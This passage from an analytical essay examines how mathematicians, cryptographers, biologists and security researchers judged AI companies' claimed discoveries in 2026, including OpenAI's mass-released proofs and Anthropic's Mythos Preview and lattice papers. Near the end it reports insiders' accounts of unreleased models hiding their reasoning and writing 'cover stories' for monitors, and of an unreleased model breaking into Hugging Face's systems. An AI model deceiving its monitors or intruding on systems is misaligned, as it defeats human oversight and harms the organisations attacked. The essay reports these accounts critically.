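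Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him. He also runs a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without that research, which he admits removes one of the group's main motives. He therefore has an interest both in praising the models' results and in playing them down.

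In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that no one person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He adds that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. He thinks it would itself be a discovery if famous problems could be solved with enough computing power.

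Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his point about borrowed theorems is good. The longitude comparison is weaker because it assumes what the two sides are disputing. Sailors wanted to know where they were and didn't care how they found out. An engineer may feel the same about a theorem, but the medallists say they care mainly about how it is proved.

The second response came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

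In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026), a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, attacks the medallists' claim that their profession nurtures students and ideas "with great care". He points to how people whose work bears on Navier–Stokes were treated. Juliusz Schauder, shut out of university posts by antisemitism, asked mathematicians abroad for help after the Nazis came to power. Many declined, and the Germans murdered him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later won the Abel Prize, was told when she applied for jobs that people did not hire women, and only one of the 25 signatories is a woman.

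Pachter agrees with the medallists that AI companies don't share the goal of understanding. His cases weaken the medallists' claim to speak for what the profession values, but they don't show that mass-produced proofs are harmless. He is also amused that people who complained about rushed announcements rushed their own.

### The advisory group

The medallists' declaration prompted OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine unpaid members include Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists.

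AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, announced itself on 21 September. The same day, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) argues for taking part. Companies had been publishing important results with what he calls "abject levels of scholarship". He argues that mathematicians who refuse to say how to do better can hardly complain afterwards, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. The declaration had also called on companies to act urgently, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to talk to one.

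Hairer expected the companies to present whatever AGMAI said in their own favour, and he knew they could ignore it. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired some academics. It could have, but hired academics would have been less free to criticise in public. Hairer says AGMAI's members had signed nothing that limited what they could say, apart from confidentiality requirements.

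### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. The group first asked companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", because the wider scientific community had no access to those models. It then gave advice for companies that continued anyway.

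If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks. AGMAI also wants companies to take extra steps with proofs that nobody understands yet. Before releasing one, a company should search the literature and cite any earlier paper that contains the same ideas, even if the model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper and deposit the result in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.

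For each result, AGMAI wants the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Proofs should be written in Lean or a similar language where possible. Otherwise, the company should state clearly what a computer has and hasn't checked. The company should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows why AGMAI would want this explanation. When a company releases many results at once, it should report how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

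Finally, the company should help pay for the work of understanding the proofs, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 papers, in 372 groups of related results. The company said most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the release with the recommendations, using OpenAI's account and the analysis in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

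| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Refused |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own on GitHub; said it was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish prompts and summaries of the reasoning | Did so for ten results |
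| Give the time and cost | Estimated an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Formalise the proofs where possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems; promised more |
| Report the failures | Said the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Fund human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI met few of these requests in full, but it disclosed more than it had on 21 September, when it gave a number and no proofs. The missing prompts matter most for attribution, because "a single prompt" could be one line stating the problem or three pages of hints from an expert, and outsiders can tell which for only ten results.

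OpenAI defended its private testing by saying that evaluating internal models helps it develop tools for scientists. A better argument would have been that unsolved problems were among the few mathematical tests that could still show improvement, since its released model had little left to gain on FrontierMath, and that these problems have no existing answers to leak. A company could run the same test after releasing a model, when mathematicians could use it too, but it would then learn later what the model can do.

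### Why a success count needs the failures

A list of 372 successes would be much more impressive if the model had tried 400 problems than if it had tried 40,000. It made about 4,000 attempts, so the success rate is roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claimed a full solution for only 63% of the 372, or about 234, which lowers the rate of full solutions to about 6%. Both rates are rough because the successes are groups of results, while the attempts are single problems.

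The failures also affect the price:

cost per success = cost per attempt × attempts ÷ successes

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per success was about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. This is still very cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, but someone planning a research budget needs to include the failed attempts.

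The number of problems a model fails on also affects how many of its published proofs may be wrong. If a model fails on 3,600 problems and in 2% of those cases writes a wrong proof that looks good enough to publish, the release would contain 72 wrong proofs. Lean removes this risk where the Lean code covers the main theorem, but for some of these papers it doesn't. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

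A bare total leaves out how hard the failed problems were. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, about five times the October figure. The two sets of problems probably differed, since the model is unlikely to have got worse in a few weeks. Such differences are why AGMAI asked about failures of comparable difficulty and about how the company chose the problems. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't explain the choice.

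### Reactions to the release

The Association for Human Mathematics, which concerned mathematicians launched in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, rejected the release outright. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the papers "documents", "files" and "manuscripts purporting to contain solutions", and mentions in the first sentence that OpenAI is facing lawsuits over plagiarism. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the association wrote. It called the release a "demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

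This wording is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because it places the papers outside mathematics before anyone has considered what they prove. The association was right that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's first request while citing AGMAI's advice. It was less fair in treating that request as AGMAI's whole position, because AGMAI had gone on to write detailed guidance for companies that refused the request.

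Tao published the statement on his blog as a guest post, as he had done with AGMAI's announcement. He had also posted Gowers's reasons for not signing, so his posting a text doesn't show that he agrees with it.

Other mathematicians were amazed. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected first responses and left out each person's affiliation and career stage, so readers could not easily weigh the responses by prestige. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two unrelated problems used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He called the solutions "deeply creative". His reaction does not fully support either camp. The model had relied on human ideas, as the medallists said, but it had also applied Sauer's trick where he,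 the person who knew it best, had not.

The result that Santens meant concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The ones in question lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the middle line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has one below 1/8, so the proof clears a quarter of the strip. It also limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the predicted number. The limit is roughly

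x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis

For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote of this result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari thought it very strong, and wrote that nobody had expected it except as part of a proof of the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues judged it unprecedented in significance but of no practical use, and perhaps not very original, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. These judgements don't conflict, because importance, usefulness and originality are different qualities. Six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis superseded the result.

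### Understanding, expert opinion and counting

The medallists and AGMAI would judge an AI result by how much it adds to human understanding. This is probably the right long-term test of whether mathematics has benefited, but it takes years to apply, and nobody knows how to measure understanding. The early evidence is mixed. Two days after the Riemann announcement, the guide to that proof was still far from complete, but people digested another of the autumn's results much faster.

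That result was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, and asks whether some choice of answers satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least about

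2^(cn) steps

on the hardest puzzles. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that on 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved this. The new methods have an exponent that grows more slowly than n, as √n does, for example. Even 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial, so the most famous question in the field, P versus NP, remains open.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. The medallists had feared that nobody would do this, but at least in this case mathematicians did. A result can also be important because it undermines earlier work. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and the refutation removes that support.

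Specialists such as Fortnow can give a verdict within days. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP in algebra that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

- determinant: ad − bc
- permanent: ad + bc

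For an n × n table, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent each have n! terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes about n³ operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", ranking it above the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Someone who measured significance by surprise might well reverse the order, since most complexity theorists already believed that VP ≠ VNP and many had relied on the exponential time hypothesis. Fortnow's ranking is good evidence of how the results matter to complexity theory, but much weaker evidence of what the models will do next. Few specialists could compare either result with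 one in geometry.

Counting makes it possible to compare results across fields. In early December a LessWrong user called djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. By this count, people or AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The earlier rate was therefore at most 31 in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. The recent rate, equivalent to 64 a year, is about 70 times as fast.

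This count is valuable because no AI company chose the list. A company can improve its success rate by picking easier problems, but this list depends on which problems mathematicians wrote about over the past decades. Everyone can also see the 68 problems that remain open. Leech and colleagues mention another list, on which OpenAI claimed 90 of the top 500 problems in its release, but AI models had ranked those problems.

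The number of mentions is a rough guide to importance. It favours crowded fields and problems with well-known names, and it can be high for a hypothesis that many papers assume but nobody is trying to prove. Counting only full resolutions also misses partial progress. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function would have scored zero because it left the Riemann hypothesis open, although Kontorovich thought it worthy of a Fields Medal.

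The counts are some evidence against the common doubt that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, as it did with the Jacobian conjecture in July. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

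## Security researchers, biologists and cryptographers judge company findings

Mathematicians judged AI proofs mainly by what they added to mathematics. In software security and cryptography, people also have to ask whether publishing a finding would help criminals. In 2026 Anthropic announced findings in software security, cryptography and molecular biology, and each time it needed people from another profession to judge the finding's importance. Cryptographers published an agreed assessment on the day Anthropic released its results, but biologists argued about whether the company had discovered anything.

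### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not put on sale. It gave access to a limited group of companies (about 50, according to The Decoder) and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before other models caught up. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model that customers could not buy.

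OpenAI had set the precedent in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt, and GPT-2 looks harmless today. But Anthropic could point to specific flaws in programs, whereas OpenAI was guessing how people might use fluent text.

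A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They also compared it with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. Opus 4.6 had written a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

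Claims that a model has found new software vulnerabilities are easier to check than most claims about AI. A model can't have memorised a vulnerability that nobody knew about, and standard tools can automatically confirm many of these findings. But publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers, and over 99% of those Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

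As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some reports it was holding back, and promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, or find a different document that produces the same string. Once a report was out, anyone could hash it and compare the strings. A match would prove that Anthropic had the report in April. It would not prove that the vulnerability was serious, but readers could judge that from the report itself, and they would notice if a promised report never appeared.

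Anthropic's largest claim was that the model had found thousands of further vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Anthropic was paying the contractors and sent them the reports it had ranked as most severe, which were probably not typical of the rest.

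### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

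Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model at first failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerned industrial equipment, but AISI later reported that the model had completed it in three of ten attempts.

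In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the public evidence on writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities separately. The evidence for exploit writing was strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

It was much less clear that the model was better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But

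vulnerabilities found = money spent looking × vulnerabilities found per dollar

and Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples, although recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

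The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had already used. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on neglected software.

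### A warning, a sales pitch or both

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". In *Mythos or mirage*, an article for the consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) told security architects to focus on the burdens such a model would put on them rather than the marketing. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

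Part of that last disagreement came from confusion over the comparisons. According to Epoch AI, some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Glasswing's members received a considerably stronger version in April.

A company that keeps a product off the market gives up sales, which makes its warning more believable than an ordinary press release. But "too dangerous to sell" is also a flattering description of a product, and Glasswing let dozens of companies try the model at Anthropic's expense. Anthropic could easily have been motivated by both caution and publicity, but its motives don't change the evidence about the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons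 for the restricted release. The outside evidence is strongest for this ability, so the warning looks sincere and well founded on this point.

Restricting access to a model also limits who can test it. Most of the early testimony came from Glasswing's members, who had free access and some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. They still offered some criticism. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher but said it had not found any new kinds of vulnerability.

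### Nine hundred and fifty agents

On 23 September Anthropic announced that a molecular biology laboratory it had opened earlier in the year had made its first discovery. Claude agents there read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese edition of an article by James O'Donnell, gives the company's account. After 21 hours, a system of 950 agents had found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and called it "reminiscent" of the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

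The comparison with CRISPR annoyed some biologists. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Japanese researchers came across the repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and nobody turned the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place until 2012. If Anthropic's pattern is anything like CRISPR, the company is only at the stage researchers had reached in 1987. Somebody had to notice the repeats, but the research that followed made them famous, and most odd patterns in DNA never become a technology.

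*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's English summary of O'Donnell's article, reports a second objection. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had already discovered the pattern. Mestre had regularly discussed his research with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied this, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

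Dated records from Mestre's laboratory could settle his claim to have been first, but his suspicion about the conversations needs different evidence. Only Anthropic has both his conversations and the agents' working notes, so outsiders can't check its denial, just as they couldn't check what OpenAI's model had learned from Tristan Buckmaster's drafts on Navier–Stokes. Nobody has shown that the denial is false. Two groups searching similar collections of DNA could well find the same pattern independently. If they did, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Anthropic's claim to novelty would fail.

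MIT Technology Review judged that the agents had done useful, tedious laboratory work but had not made a discovery. It considered narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying legitimate science, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. That smaller claim would probably have upset few people. Anthropic instead announced that its system had made a discovery, which invited biologists to apply their own standard for the word, and the result did not meet it. Harrington suggested that companies keep the standard high so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

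### The lattice papers

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of the encryption now in use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements called post-quantum standards. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

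Cryptographers had already judged AI results that summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future standard. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours later, and that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. Researchers had been free to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review, so its withdrawal was a success for Anthropic's model. Three days after the HAWK announcement, a researcher named Simon posted a separate result that would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA if correct. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that three other researchers had refuted it by 15 August.

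By late November there were rumours that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects the internet. On 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that 21 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced the group on X, and then had to explain that it was independent of his employer.

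The next day Anthropic published four papers, with proofs checked in Lean. One described a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three strengthened confidence in a slower type of lattice system. CIRG published its verdict the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that Anthropic had shared the results with several members two weeks earlier, on 16 November.

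The members tried to make the attack as efficient as they could, with help from AI models, and then estimated what it would cost against the real standards. The new attack is faster than older ones only asymptotically, meaning for problems that are large enough. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that an old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a new one needs 10³⁰ × n². At n = 100 they need

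- old method: about 10³⁰ steps
- new method: 10³⁴ steps

so the new method is 10,000 times slower, although it wins from about n = 114 and is vastly faster after that. Anthropic's attack is in a similar position. Against even the weakest versions of the two standards, CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best older attacks need much less computation and are still hopelessly impractical.

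CIRG concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". It advised organisations to keep moving to those standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would reduce the resources needed to break real systems.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits the following day, Ryan (2026) also said that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had said that the attack posed no real-world risk, although Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company had become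 somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counted the failures against the slower type of system as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. Because a failed attack is stronger evidence when more effort went into it, CIRG urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, had asked OpenAI to report its failures for much the same reason.

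### Why the cryptographers agreed sooner

The cryptographers had a finding they could check at their desks. The biologists could check that the pattern exists, but nobody can work out what it does from the DNA sequence alone. That takes several years of experiments, far longer than the two weeks they had.

Cryptographers also share a measure of harm. They count the operations an attack needs, compare the total with that of the best known attack, and ask whether anyone has the resources to carry it out. Even rival cryptographers usually get roughly the same answer. Biologists have no comparable number for how much a pattern must explain before it counts as a discovery. The argument over Mythos Preview fell between these two cases. Security researchers could agree on whether a particular vulnerability was real and roughly how bad it was, but there was no agreed unit for "a leap in capability,"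 so Epoch had to assemble an index to measure it.

Procedure also helped, though CIRG had been public for only a few days and had no written rules. With HAWK, Anthropic had followed the profession's existing practice of showing an attack privately to the people it affects before publishing it. Some specialists therefore already knew the lattice papers when reporters called. Two weeks of private review by specialists such as Mestre might have raised the question of priority before the biology announcement.

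The judges still had interests of their own. CIRG member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Other members, such as Nadia Heninger and Phong Nguyen, are known for breaking cryptographic systems. This mixture is reassuring, as is the professional incentive to find errors. The papers are public, so anyone can try to show that CIRG badly underestimated the attack, and a cryptographer who succeeded would become famous.

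The agreement was also easier to reach because Anthropic claimed less. It told cryptographers that its attack was theoretical, which they confirmed, whereas it told biologists that its agents had made a discovery reminiscent of CRISPR. If Anthropic had said in the lattice announcement that Claude had broken post-quantum encryption, cryptographers would have been just as angry as the biologists, although they could have refuted the claim faster.

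### When the findings are secret

On 2 December, two days after CIRG's assessment, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Almost no cryptographers could examine the findings. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

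In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they did not name any algorithm in the statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research.

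There is a good case for withholding the details. Software companies can often repair a vulnerability within Anthropic's 135 days, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and anyone who learned the method in the meantime could use it. But secrecy also means that hardly anyone can say whether the government's advice is proportionate. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they speak, they risk losing access to the biggest event in their field during their careers.

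People without the details had to rely on hints. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to infer which systems were weak by "reading between the lines" of the NSA's recommendations. Valsorda maintains a respected cryptographic library and reasoned carefully, but he was interpreting a government's choice of words. Two days earlier, his colleagues had been estimating the resources needed for a published attack. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, called the matter serious, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into it. Neither gave evidence, so readers could compare only their positions and reputations. The physicists in Collins's study of gravitational waves relied on similar grounds when their experiments could not settle the question.

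Soghoian points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. CIRG's assessment also covers only that work. No independent body has published a verdict on the secret findings, so the public has even less information about them than it had from METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

The best public evidence that the findings are serious is that Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Moving that quickly is expensive and risks breaking things, so the companies presumably believe their own results. But their decision doesn't show how much disruption other organisations should accept to move equally fast. Soghoian worries that many will panic and take important systems down in the process.

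The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging these findings because it protects American communications and also breaks other countries' codes, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unknown. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. He wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. A briefed panel could publish its conclusion about the danger without revealing the method, much as METR did about research speed. The companies could also publish hashes of their results now so that they can later prove what they had found.

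The government seems to be moving toward restricting outside review. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the agency. Under such rules, Anthropic might not have been free to send its lattice results to academic cryptographers on 16 November, which would have left CIRG with nothing to assess.

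## How alignment researchers read capability claims

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any now on sale. They have to choose which dangers to work on before much of the evidence is public, so they often depend on hints, as cryptographers did when they tried to interpret the NSA's advice. Researchers at AI companies see more of the evidence but usually can't share it.

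### Where the evidence comes from

Company reports contain the most detail about new models, but companies write them while looking for customers and investors. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox vulnerabilities. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had repeated the company's success rates, 72% for the new model and 1% for the previous one. But the test used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some critical defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. Without those bugs, the new model's rate was 4.4%, which is still above 1% but a much smaller advance than Wiblin's listeners would have imagined.

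Some reports are too vague to be much use. Axios reported that Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That description could fit a very wide range of capability gains.

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to flatter a model. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have limited evaluators' access and given them very little time. A model may therefore have dangerous abilities that a hurried evaluator didn't find.

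Researchers can also run their own tests, but then they have to decide what the scores mean. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a language model's score depends on wording, settings and context as well as ability. Averaging over many questions reduces random noise but not necessarily these effects, and most benchmarks word each question in only one way. What a score means also depends on how one thinks ability works. In one theory that Jo and Wilson discuss, people succeed at a task only if they have every skill it requires. Suppose a cyberattack requires three skills. A model with two of them fails every time, just like a model with none, although it needs only one more skill to succeed. A researcher who sees both failures as signs of safety may not anticipate that the next release could carry out the attack.

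### What employees report

Employees can describe models that outsiders have not seen. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many staff no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for their monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

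OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Outsiders can confirm part of this account. Unreleased models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the companies had stronger models than the ones they sold. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether anyone can control those models. Readers don't know which tests the sources saw, how many of the sources work at the companies, or how many of their colleagues disagree. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

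Named witnesses are easier to assess. Jacob Coxon, who spent over two years at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reported his accusation that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He also told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and valued his account of what people inside the companies think. But Marcus rejected the prediction of extinction and complained that the media rarely separate what Coxon can know from what he is guessing. It seems right to apply that distinction to most insiders' claims.

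Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen more, but they may also have joined early because they were already worried.

### How much an interested claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to use a claim from someone with a stake in it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's new model can carry out a certain cyberattack unaided. The company would announce this 95% of the time if it were true. Because it wants attention and may fool itself, it would also announce it 50% of the time if it were false. All these numbers are invented. After the announcement, the chance that the claim is true is

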